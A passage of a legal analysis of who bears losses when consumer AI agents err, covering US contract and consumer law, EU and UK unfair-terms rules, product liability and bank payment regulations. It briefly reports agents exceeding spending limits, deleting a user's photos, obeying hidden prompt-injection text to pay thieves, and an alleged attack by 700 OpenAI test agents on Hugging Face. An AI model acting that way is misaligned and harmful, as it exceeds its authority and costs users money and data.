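Unconscionability is not the only limit. Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a contract can't exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963) extended this to ordinary negligence when a service affects the public interest. A hospital had admitted a patient only after the patient signed a release, and the court refused to enforce it. The court listed six typical features of such services, not all of which have to be present:

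| Feature | Consumer AI agent |
|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | Probably |
| The service is very important, often a necessity | Not for most people yet |
| The business serves any member of the public | Mostly |
| The business has much greater bargaining power | Yes |
| Customers sign a standard form and can't pay more for protection against negligence | Yes, in the main consumer terms |
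| The customer's person or property is under the business's control | Partly, through connected accounts |

Courts could uphold these clauses simply because AI agents are not an essential service. California courts regularly uphold liability releases for gyms and other recreation, and an agent that books holidays looks more like a gym than a hospital. The outcome could be different for someone who relies on an agent because of a disability, or if banks and public offices begin to assume that everyone has one.

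In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), which followed a child's drowning at a city camp, the California Supreme Court refused to let a release excuse gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. SpaceXSI's liability cap has an express exception for gross negligence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's caps do not, but they apply only as far as the law permits.

The court strengthened these limits in two decisions in 2025. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*, it held that section 1668 also prohibits caps on damages for wilful injury, but that companies can still limit damages for a simple breach of contract. *Whitehead v. City of Oakland* concerned a cyclist who had signed a release before a group training ride and was hurt on a badly maintained road. The release did not protect the city from a claim that it had violated its statutory duty to keep the road safe. A provider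 would therefore have difficulty using its terms to avoid a law that required agents to ask before making non-refundable purchases.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes one possible defence, according to CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). People and companies sued over an AI system that they built, changed or used can't put the blame on the system itself. The law still allows a provider to argue that the user was partly at fault. It also applies to users, so a person sued over an agent's defamatory email could not simply blame the software.

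Texas law could also help Grok users. Texas courts generally enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the contract expressly states it. SpaceXSI's indemnity covers claims arising from use of the service but doesn't mention the company's negligence.

### When the agent clicks "Buy"

The parent might try to cancel the purchase with the airline instead. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law with rules for automated contracts. Under section 14, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The family therefore can't cancel the booking just because nobody was watching the agent.

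Section 10 gives people a limited right to undo their mistakes, and sellers can't remove it in their terms. Suppose the parent personally orders 11 tickets instead of one on an automated website that offers no chance to check or correct the order. The parent can cancel by promptly reporting the mistake, following reasonable instructions for returning the tickets, and not using or benefiting from them.

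But the error must be "made by the individual" while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". The airline's website is another person's electronic agent, but the parent's own agent misread the school's messages. On a literal reading, the section doesn't cover that mistake.

The parent could argue that a program is only a tool, so its errors legally belong to the person using it. UETA's official comments describe electronic agents this way, and the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant "a tool, not a person" in August. But the same reasoning would make the agent's clicks the parent's. If the airline showed a review page before payment and the agent clicked past it, the parent would have had a chance to correct the error and would lose the right to cancel.

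The result would probably be the same if the parent had typed the wrong date into the chat, because the parent would have made the error while dealing with the provider's software, but the contract to be cancelled is with the airline. The parent could still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, but it usually helps only if the other side knew of the mistake or caused it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. None of these conditions is met when an airline sells a normal ticket at a normal price.

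The Ninth Circuit's remark came from *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which Amazon is trying to keep Perplexity's assistant from shopping on its site. The court held that the users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers, so Perplexity was unlikely to have broken the federal anti-hacking law. Providers could cite this to argue that the user is the one acting. But McCarthy quotes the court's warning that it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims. The ruling may not be final, since Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

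### What makes a practice unfair to the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act without waiting for a customer to sue. It can treat a practice as unfair if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Many small losses can amount to a substantial injury. If a provider has a million subscribers and one in 500 loses $1,140 a year, those 2,000 people lose a total of $2.28 million a year.

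The evidence on supervision matters most to whether consumers can reasonably avoid the injury. In *Davis v. HSBC* (2012), the Ninth Circuit explained that people can reasonably avoid an injury if they have reason to expect it and the means to prevent it, or if they know of practical ways to limit it afterwards. The customer lost his challenge to a credit card's annual fee because the terms disclosed the fee and he could have cancelled the card. A provider would similarly argue that its warnings gave users the chance to avoid the harm.

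Knowing that agents make mistakes is less useful than knowing about a fee, however. A fee is certain and a customer can avoid it by cancelling, while a warning about prompt injection doesn't tell a user which page contains an injection. The research on monitoring and approval requests suggests that many users have reason to expect mistakes but lack the means to catch them. A provider could argue that users can avoid all such harm by not using an agent, but that argument would excuse almost any dangerous feature of an optional product, and the FTC has not generally applied the test that way. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC acknowledged that people could avoid many injuries by hiring experts to test products, but considered this too expensive to expect. SpaceXSI's requirement that users arrange "testing" has a similar problem.

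In 2016, a federal judge found that Amazon had acted unfairly by charging parents, without their informed consent, for purchases that children made inside apps. Amazon later agreed to a settlement that made more than $70 million available for refunds. The case is most comparable to an agent buying something without asking, and less comparable to a parent giving an agent a credit card and telling it to buy flights.

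The FTC would weigh the benefits of the particular practice, not of agents in general. Letting an agent make non-refundable purchases without confirmation saves users a few seconds, which is a small benefit if it leads to many losses. But if users approve most requests without reading them, requiring confirmation wouldn't prevent much harm, so the FTC would need to identify a safeguard that would work.

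The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against contract terms that people have signed. In 1985, a federal appeals court upheld an FTC rule that banned several clauses in consumer credit contracts, including some that let lenders seize household goods.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders were for a study, which the FTC can conduct without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. They were not about agents that spend money or clauses that make users supervise them. If the FTC did bring a case over such a clause and won, refunds might still be slow, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC can't use its main route to federal court to obtain money for consumers.

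State officials have sued over other kinds of harm. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over an alleged attack by 700 AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026)). These were OpenAI's own test agents, which no customer was supposed to be supervising. In another case against OpenAI, Florida's attorney general has argued that the company's product was defective or lacked adequate safeguards, according to CPI. A court could rule on either claim without considering whether a consumer should have caught an agent's mistake. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned tell developers that the division of liability among developers, platforms and users "remains unresolved".

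### Will a court get the chance to decide?

Many disputes over agents may never produce a public ruling. OpenAI requires customers to take most claims to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge, and prohibits class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. Customers can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, but few are likely to, since they would have to read the clause and expect a dispute.

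California courts once treated many class-action waivers in consumer contracts as unconscionable. The US Supreme Court ended that in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), which held that federal arbitration law overrides the state's rule. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a waiver even though pursuing a claim individually would have cost more than the claim was worth.

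A class-action waiver greatly reduces the incentive to sue. If 2,000 users each lost $1,140, a lawyer who brought a successful class action for a third of the money would earn $760,000. A lawyer who won one user's case on the same terms would earn $380, which wouldn't pay for an expert on how people supervise machines.

OpenAI's customers can bring individual claims more cheaply in small claims court, which in California hears claims by individuals for up to $12,500. That might work well for the parent, but the judgment would set no precedent, and arbitration awards generally don't either.

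Customers can also file arbitration claims together. When the same lawyers bring at least 25 similar claims within 90 days of each other, OpenAI's terms group them in batches of up to 50, so 2,000 users would need at least 40 proceedings. Different arbitrators could disagree about the same clause. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found a harsher set of mass-arbitration rules for Ticketmaster customers unconscionable and refused to enforce it.

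SpaceXSI's terms send disputes to court, but only in two Texas counties, and rule out juries and class actions. If a court refuses to enforce the choice of Texas, the terms require arbitration in one of those counties instead, with each side normally paying its own costs. Users must also bring federal claims within a year where the law allows such a short deadline. A Californian who lost $1,140 would probably not pursue a claim under these terms. Amazon also limited its shoppers' options in August by restoring compulsory arbitration and a class-action waiver, according to PPC Land.

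Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause or class-action waiver, and they send disputes to the courts in San Francisco. In November, a judge there let part of a proposed class action continue, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The suit alleges that Anthropic misled customers about how much they could use the more expensive versions of Claude.

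The first ruling on a duty to supervise an agent could therefore come from a dispute over Claude. A class action over agents' mistakes would still be difficult, because users gave different instructions and had different chances to notice the problem. A claim that the clause itself is unfair, or that the advertising misled everyone in the same way, would fit a class action better. The FTC and state attorneys general never agreed to arbitrate, so they could also sue any of these companies in court.

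## What do European and British consumer laws say?

European consumers can challenge a supervision clause more directly than Americans can. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 (93/13/EEC), an unfair term in a standard-form contract does not bind the consumer. A judge who has the necessary facts must check for unfairness even if the consumer doesn't raise the issue. Britain kept almost the same test after leaving the EU.

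### How the EU tests a term

Under the directive, a term that the consumer did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the two sides' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. Good faith requires the trader to deal fairly with consumers and take their legitimate interests into account. As in America, courts consider the circumstances when the parties made the contract, as well as its other terms.

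The leading case is *Aziz v Catalunyacaixa* (C-415/11). In 2007 Mohamed Aziz borrowed €138,000 from a Spanish savings bank against the family home. The contract let the bank demand the whole loan after one missed payment, charge 18.75% interest on late payments and calculate the debt itself. Aziz stopped paying in 2008 and later lost the home. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice told national courts how to apply the two parts of the definition:

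- **Imbalance:** compare the consumer's position under the term with the position under national law if the contract did not contain it.
- **Good faith:** ask whether a trader dealing fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

In *Constructora Principado* (2014), the court added that a term can cause a significant imbalance even if little money is at stake. The term need only seriously worsen the consumer's legal position, for example by adding an obligation that national law would not impose. A duty to supervise an agent could be such an obligation.

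Written terms must also be in plain, intelligible language, and courts resolve any doubt about their meaning in the consumer's favour. In *Kásler* (2014), a case about foreign-currency mortgages, the court held that terms must be grammatically clear and must also let consumers work out the economic consequences for themselves.

An annex to the directive lists terms that may be unfair. The most relevant entry covers terms that inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when the trader performs badly. Another covers terms that let the trader change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. The list is only a guide, so a court still has to apply the full test.

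### Applying the test to a supervision clause

Suppose the family that lost $1,140 on flights for the wrong week lives in Madrid and used one of OpenAI's dots. OpenAI might rely on two sentences in its service terms. One makes the user responsible for what the dot does, and the other requires oversight "appropriate" to the task and its consequences.

OpenAI might first argue that the court can't review these sentences. The directive exempts terms that define the main subject of the contract, if they are in plain language, and OpenAI could describe its product as an agent that the user supervises. But the Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. The essential bargain is probably that OpenAI supplies an agent and the customer pays for it, so supervision would be a secondary duty.

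The word "appropriate" may also fail the transparency requirement. A parent can't tell from it whether approving the purchase was enough, or what a mistake would cost. Even if no contract can list every possible task, OpenAI could give examples, as Google does on its help page.

The court would next consider what rights the family would have without the clause. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital content and services, a digital service must match its description and perform as well as a consumer can reasonably expect, given what the provider has said in public. A provider can fall below that standard only if it specifically told the customer about the shortcoming and the customer separately accepted it. Accepting the terms as a whole would not count, so a general warning about errors is unlikely to be enough.

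National law determines whether the family can also recover the cost of the flights, and it often takes the customer's own carelessness into account. Section 254 of the German Civil Code, for instance, reduces damages if the injured party's fault contributed to the loss. A clause that only requires ordinary care therefore changes little, but one that makes the user bear every loss removes a claim the user might otherwise have had.

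The *Aziz* test asks whether a fair trader could reasonably expect the parent to have agreed to this term in a negotiation. The trader could probably expect a parent to agree to read the dates in an approval request before a non-refundable purchase. It could hardly expect the parent to accept every loss from actions the agent takes overnight, or on instructions in invisible text, when the company sells the agent as able to work unattended. A company that knows how many bad requests people approve would find it especially hard to argue that a well-informed customer would promise to catch them all.

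OpenAI's best reply would be that customers might prefer a cheaper subscription without cover for such losses, which it could also argue in America. The strength of this argument would again depend on how common the losses are.

The sentence on responsibility for the dot's actions is open to challenge if OpenAI uses it to defeat every claim. The duty to monitor payment accounts and report errors promptly would probably be enforceable, because it requires little and most people would agree to it.

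In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), a Spanish case, the EU Court of Justice ruled that national courts may not narrow or otherwise rewrite unfair terms to save them, because traders would then risk little by including them. A California judge could narrow the clause, enforcing it against a user who typed the wrong month but not against one whose agent obeyed hidden text. In the EU, the same clause, if unfair, would bind neither user. OpenAI could probably still argue under general law that the user who typed the wrong month had caused the loss.

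EU law lets approved consumer organisations ask a court to stop a company from using an unfair term, even if no consumer has yet suffered a loss. The small size of individual claims is therefore less of an obstacle than in America.

### The British version

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses the directive's definition of unfairness, but also covers terms that the consumer negotiated and notices outside the contract. Google's help page on auto browse makes the user responsible for Gemini's mistakes. That statement might count as such a notice, in which case it would have to be fair too.

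British courts do not always side with the consumer. Barry Beavis stayed almost an hour too long in a shopping-centre car park that allowed two hours' free parking, and the operator charged him £85. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the Supreme Court applied *Aziz* and found the charge fair because prominent signs announced it, the free parking depended on it, and a reasonable motorist would have agreed to it.

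A provider could compare its supervision clause to the parking rule, which Beavis could follow by looking at a clock. The comparison works for duties that are just as easy, such as checking the dates on a clear request. It doesn't work for spotting invisible text, which users can't see however closely they look.

The Act also gives consumers rights that a trader can't remove. These rights differ between services and digital content (data that a trader supplies in digital form). An agent that runs on the provider's computers looks more like a service, while an app on the user's phone looks more like digital content, and many agents combine the two.

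| | Service | Digital content |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider owes | Reasonable care and skill | Satisfactory quality, fitness for purpose and a match with the description |
| What the parent would have to show | The provider was careless in designing or running the agent | The agent was worse than a reasonable person would expect, even if nobody was careless |
| Can the terms exclude this liability? | No | No |
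| Can the terms limit it? | Only if the customer can still recover at least the price paid, and the limit is fair | No |

The Act treats a term that narrows a trader's duty as if it excluded liability. A provider therefore can't avoid its duty of care by stating in its terms that the user must check the agent's work.

These rights do not guarantee a perfect agent. A reasonable person might be satisfied with one that misreads a date once in 10,000 bookings, and the parent would need evidence that this mistake came from a fault in the product. A provider is also not liable under the quality standard for a defect it specifically pointed out before the sale. The quality rules for digital content generally apply only if the consumer paid for it, or for something it came with, so users of a free agent may have less protection.

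In Britain, if digital content damages a consumer's device or other data and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the trader must repair it or pay compensation. A British user who lost files to an AI agent, as one person lost about 15 years of family photos to Claude Cowork, could rely on this rule if the agent counted as digital content. Any term limiting the compensation would have to be fair.

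### What the British regulator has told companies

Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to enforce these rules without going to court first. It can decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. By October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under these powers, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). In the previous six months it had imposed fines of more than £11.8 million and ordered over £2.3 million in redress. It had also updated its guidance on unfair contract terms.

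The UK's Competition and Markets Authority began publishing on AI agents in March. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that businesses are as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company designed it. It says they should test the agent before using it, check regularly that it behaves as intended, fix problems quickly, and have someone "with appropriate experience" review its work.

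Most of the guidance is about businesses that use agents to serve customers, such as by handling refunds. But one of its examples is a service whose agent finds deals for consumers, and the CMA has since cited the guidance in connection with personal agents. The tasks the guidance gives businesses closely resemble the "safeguards, testing, and monitoring" that SpaceXSI requires of people using Grok at home.

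On the same day, the CMA also published *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), its research on the benefits and risks of AI agents. The paper warns that people who keep delegating tasks may become worse at noticing errors, unless the design includes clear boundaries, prompts and ways to override the agent. For a hypothetical agent that manages a household's shopping and finances, the CMA suggests safeguards including compulsory confirmation for high-risk actions, detailed logs, and liability "if agent acts outside customer instructions".

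That last safeguard would help the parent, who asked for the new holiday week and got a different one. But the CMA offers the case only as an illustration, and does not say whether an agent that misunderstands an instruction has acted outside that instruction.

British regulators expected personal agents to arrive soon. The CMA works with the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, explains how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expected of the companies launching them.

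Meta launched Muse in the UK eight days later, and the CMA (2026) issued a statement the same day. It said that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about an agent's limits and risks, and that suppliers are responsible for acting on those risks. Terms must match the marketing and "should not contain surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". A company that advertises an agent with "no learning curve" may therefore find it harder to defend a clause that requires skilled oversight.

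In *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more liability*, Bambridge (2026) compared Meta's British and American terms and concluded that the British terms, which Meta revised in talks with the CMA, give users more protection. Because the changes came from negotiation, they do not establish which clauses a court would find unfair.

The CMA also advised consumers to check an agent's settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, to set permissions and approvals to match the risks they accept, and perhaps to start slowly. Most people can do these things, and none of them requires catching a mistake as it happens.

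### The same agent under two contracts

OpenAI and SpaceXSI have different terms for people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI puts them in a separate document, the *Europe Terms of Use*, while SpaceXSI adds a list of European rules to the end of its general terms. The version of OpenAI's document compared here is undated and still refers to an EU complaints platform that closed in July 2025, so OpenAI may have revised it since.

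| | American terms | European terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: responsibility for the agent | User is responsible for a dot's actions and must oversee it | Same service terms form part of the contract |
| OpenAI: quality | No warranty | Promises reasonable skill and care |
| OpenAI: liability to consumers | Greater of $100 and 12 months' fees | No fixed cap; covers losses caused by OpenAI's breach or reasonably foreseeable at the start |
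| SpaceXSI: responsibility for the agent | User is responsible for "Agentic Actions" and for monitoring | No change |
| SpaceXSI: quality | "As is" | "As is" clause stays, but consumers also have their legal guarantee |
| SpaceXSI: liability to consumers | Greater of $100 and all fees paid | Separate clause almost identical to OpenAI's |
| SpaceXSI: indemnity from consumers | Yes | No |

Both companies have kept the user's supervision duties but changed what happens when something goes wrong. If OpenAI had failed to use reasonable care, a European parent who had subscribed for a year could claim the full $1,140 for the flights, rather than the American maximum of $240. Even if OpenAI had used reasonable care, the parent could argue that a wrong booking was foreseeable, because providers themselves warn about such errors.

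The supervision clause would still matter, because both companies accept liability only for losses they cause. OpenAI could argue that the parent caused the loss by approving the dates, and the parent would reply that the dot had chosen them.

Under OpenAI's European terms, people who use the service for business face the same cap as Americans, and organisations must also give an indemnity. A freelance photographer who asks a dot to book flights for a job could therefore recover far less than a parent who uses one to book the same flights for a holiday.

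SpaceXSI's European terms are harder to interpret. They expressly remove the indemnity but do not expressly remove the $100 cap, although the European clause on liability contains no cap. A court would probably interpret this in the consumer's favour. The general terms still deny all liability for the agent's actions "to the fullest extent permitted by law", so a reader who does not know the law cannot tell how much liability remains.

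The companies also differ on where a customer can sue. OpenAI accepts the customer's local courts and law. SpaceXSI chooses Irish law and requires customers to sue in Ireland "to the extent permitted by law", while reserving the right to sue them in their home courts. EU and British rules generally let consumers sue in their home courts whatever the contract says, but the clause might still deter a customer in Madrid who doesn't know this.

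### When an agent causes damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation without a contract or proof of carelessness. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The directive exempts free, open-source software that developers supply outside any business, which might include OpenClaw.

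A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer is liable if the defect caused death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Damage to property or data used only for work isn't covered.

| What the agent did | Would the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Turned off a home's heating in winter, so that the pipes burst | Yes, if the agent was defective |
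| Permanently deleted family photos | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Sent private messages to a stranger | Probably not, because a loss of privacy alone does not count |
| Bought non-refundable flights for the wrong week | Probably not |

The directive probably doesn't cover the flights because the family lost money but suffered no injury, property damage or data loss. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, which should not trigger liability by itself under the directive's introductory notes. The parent would have to rely on the contract or payment rules.

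Where the directive applies, a contract can't exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A court can still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A provider might argue that someone who approved deleting a folder without looking was at fault. The court would decide that under national law, so a clause requiring constant monitoring would not by itself determine the outcome.

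A third party's actions do not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the damage. This could help a user whose agent deleted files because of a prompt injection. The user would have to show that the agent's weakness was a defect, but courts can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

OpenAI might argue that the 1985 directive still governs dots, because it first offered them in Europe on 2 December, a week before the new directive's cut-off. It is uncertain whether the 1985 directive covers software. A substantial update might bring dots under the new directive. Great Britain still has its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is similarly unclear about software.

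### The AI Act's rules on human oversight

The EU AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they normally don't cover an ordinary agent that shops, books holidays or handles email. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The high-risk category includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices.

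The Act also places duties on "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI systems. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The Act therefore doesn't require the parent to supervise a dot, and a provider can't cite it as the source of such a duty.

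EU lawmakers took the view that effective oversight requires a suitably designed system and a trained person with the time and authority to oversee it. A consumer could cite this view when arguing that a supervision clause is unfair, though it would not bind the court. The provider could answer that lawmakers deliberately limited these requirements to more dangerous systems.

Even the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

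A planned EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, could cover consumer agents more directly. The European Commission has been considering rules on manipulative design, addictive features, unfair personalisation and problems with digital contracts, and it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, and companies would normally get time to prepare. Disputes over a consumer's duty to supervise an agent will therefore probably depend on the 1993 directive for the next few years.

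## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

Few families would go to court over $1,140. The parent whose agent booked the wrong week would probably call the airline first and then the bank.

| Possible payer | Why it might pay | What the family could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | Its cancellation policy, or rules that require one | A full refund within the first day, probably nothing later |
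| Agent's provider | A breach of contract or carelessness | At most $240 under OpenAI's American terms, if the claim succeeds |
| Bank or card issuer | Laws on unauthorised payments and billing errors | Probably nothing |
| Payment service, such as PayPal | Its own purchase protection | Nothing, unless the protection covers an agent's mistakes |
| Family | Nobody else has to | Whatever is left |

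The airline is the most promising of these, but only for the first day. For bookings made directly with the airline at least a week before departure, American rules require the airline either to hold a reservation without payment for 24 hours or to let customers cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking. Most airlines let customers cancel, so a parent who noticed the wrong dates the same evening would usually get a full refund.

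After that, the airline owes the user nothing, because it sold a valid ticket at the advertised price. Whether the bank owes the user anything depends mainly on how the agent paid.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from American consumers' bank accounts. It limits consumers' losses from "unauthorized" transfers. A transfer is unauthorized if another person starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

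However, if the customer gave someone a means of access, such as a card or a password, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised under the definition until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. According to the official commentary, a customer who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable even if that person spends more than the customer allowed.

The regulation doesn't mention AI agents, and its definition of a "person" includes companies but not software. A bank could make two arguments, either of which would leave the parent to bear the loss. It could argue that the agent is the parent's tool, so the parent started the transfer, or that the provider started the transfer through its software, using access the parent had supplied.

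The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, has said that the federal limit on customers' liability "may not apply when agents are involved". But *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same law. Both could be right, because such an exception would favour banks when an agent misbehaves, but a bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and an agent's login may look to the bank just like a thief's.

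If a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's loss depends on how quickly they report it:

| When the customer tells the bank | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that someone stole the card or password | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the first unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus any later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |

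The bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can usually take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. A customer who writes a PIN on the card keeps the same protection, according to the commentary. The Act also prohibits any agreement that waives a customer's rights under it, so a bank can't use its terms to make customers pay for transfers that the law treats as unauthorised. The bank can still argue that a particular transfer was authorised.

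### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But the use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder did something to make them look authorised.

In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), Robert Martin lent a card to a business associate, with permission to charge up to $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit on liability for unauthorized charges did not apply, because Martin had voluntarily let the associate use the card. A parent who gives an agent a card number and a $1,200 limit is in much the same position if the agent spends $1,900.

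Credit cards offer better protection against bad sellers than debit cards do. Cardholders can dispute a "billing error", which includes a charge for something that never arrived or that differed from what the seller agreed to supply. They have to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. They can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation, whereas a debit card customer has already paid and has to get the money back.

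None of this helps with the family's flights. The airline charged the agreed price and supplied the tickets the agent ordered, so the statement contains no billing error. The parent could tell the issuer that the purchase was unauthorised, but that would be untrue, and the agent's records would probably show that the parent had authorised it.

### Overspending, deception and ambiguity

The law separates mistakes that feel much the same to the person who has lost the money:

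| What happened | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spent $1,900 despite a $1,200 limit | The user probably pays | The user probably pays |
| A thief tricked the agent into revealing a password or card number, then used it | The bank pays all but $50 if the user reports promptly | The issuer pays all but $50 |
| Hidden text on a web page led the agent to pay a thief | Unclear, but the user may have to pay | The issuer probably pays if the thief posed as a shop and sent nothing |
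| The instruction was ambiguous, and the agent guessed wrong | The user pays | The user pays |

The two kinds of deception differ in who makes the payment. A thief who uses a stolen password never had the customer's permission, and the commentary to Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access through fraud. If the agent sends the money, a bank would compare the user to a customer who is scammed into making the transfer personally, which Regulation E generally doesn't cover. The user could reply that a thief who controls the agent is using the account without permission, because the user gave access to the agent and not to the thief. No settled rule decides between these arguments.

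A bank would more likely treat the family's case as ambiguity than as overspending, even though the parent asked for the new holiday week and the agent bought flights for a different one. The bank would see that an agent with permission to buy flights bought them for less than the limit. It has no access to the school's two messages and no practical way to decide which week the parent meant.

KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported in October that several banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and ING, had said customers may have to pay if an agent misunderstands them. According to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan Chase's services for merchants, said it was not clear who would be responsible for fixing a purchase that an agent invents.

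### Banks write their own supervision clauses

In November 2026, Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its *Online User Agreement*. It advises customers not to let such agents into their accounts at all. For customers who do so anyway, it sets out four rules:

- **Actions:** the bank will treat everything the agent does as authorised by the customer.
- **Mistakes:** the customer is responsible if the agent misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".
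- **Leaks:** if someone else gets hold of the password that the customer gave the agent, the bank will treat that person's actions as authorised too.
- **Monitoring:** the customer must monitor the agent to ensure that its activities are "accurate, complete and within the scope of the authority you provided".

The duty to monitor in Citi's terms is stricter than anything in OpenAI's. OpenAI asks for oversight that is "appropriate" to the task, while Citi asks the customer to *ensure* a result. A customer could watch every step and still break Citi's rule, for example because a prompt injection was invisible.

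The rule on mistakes may change little in practice, because Regulation E already leaves most of those losses with a customer who shared a password. The rule on leaks is much harder to defend, because a customer who gives a password to an agent has not given it to the thief who steals it. The thief's transfers should still count as unauthorised, and the Act doesn't let customers sign away the resulting protection. The sentence on leaks also omits the exception for applicable law.

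The clause could still affect customers who never challenge it. Someone who reads that the bank considers a theft authorised may not report it, and they can lose more each day they delay.

The section also applies only to agents that use the bank's website or app, where a customer can make wire transfers, pay bills and take cash advances. It doesn't cover an agent that types a Citi card number into an airline's site, so who pays for the family's purchase would depend on the card agreement and Regulation Z. The bank's own AI tools are exempt from the section, but the exemption doesn't commit the bank to paying for their mistakes.

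Other banks have similar policies. Human-Centered Change and Innovation's *AI Agent Liability* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that PNC, Citizens, JPMorgan and Bank of America said they would not reverse transactions started by automated assistants, even if they were mistakes.

Some financial companies try to keep agents out. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley has banned all third-party access to customers' accounts, and that the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks agents when it detects them. Schwab's chief executive said this was rare because few people yet use agents for their finances.

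Banks have a better excuse for these clauses than providers do. A bank didn't build the agent, can't see the user's instructions and earns nothing from the subscription. If it had to refund every loss caused by a misunderstanding, all its customers would pay for the mistakes of the few who use agents. But a bank can take some easy precautions, such as delaying an unusually large transfer to a new recipient, and it has less reason to take them if its customers bear every loss.

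### California's inquiry and the "abusive" standard

California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026). Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026) reports that Rohit Chopra, head of the state's Business and Consumer Services Agency and former head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, announced in August that his agency would investigate how businesses use AI and chatbots. The agency includes the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI).

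The DFPI can act against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. As the Daily Journal explains, it has to interpret "abusive" consistently with the Dodd-Frank Act, the federal law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Under that law, a practice is abusive if it materially interferes with people's ability to understand a term. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

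- their lack of understanding of the product's risks, costs or conditions
- their inability to protect their own interests when they choose or use the product
- their reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests.

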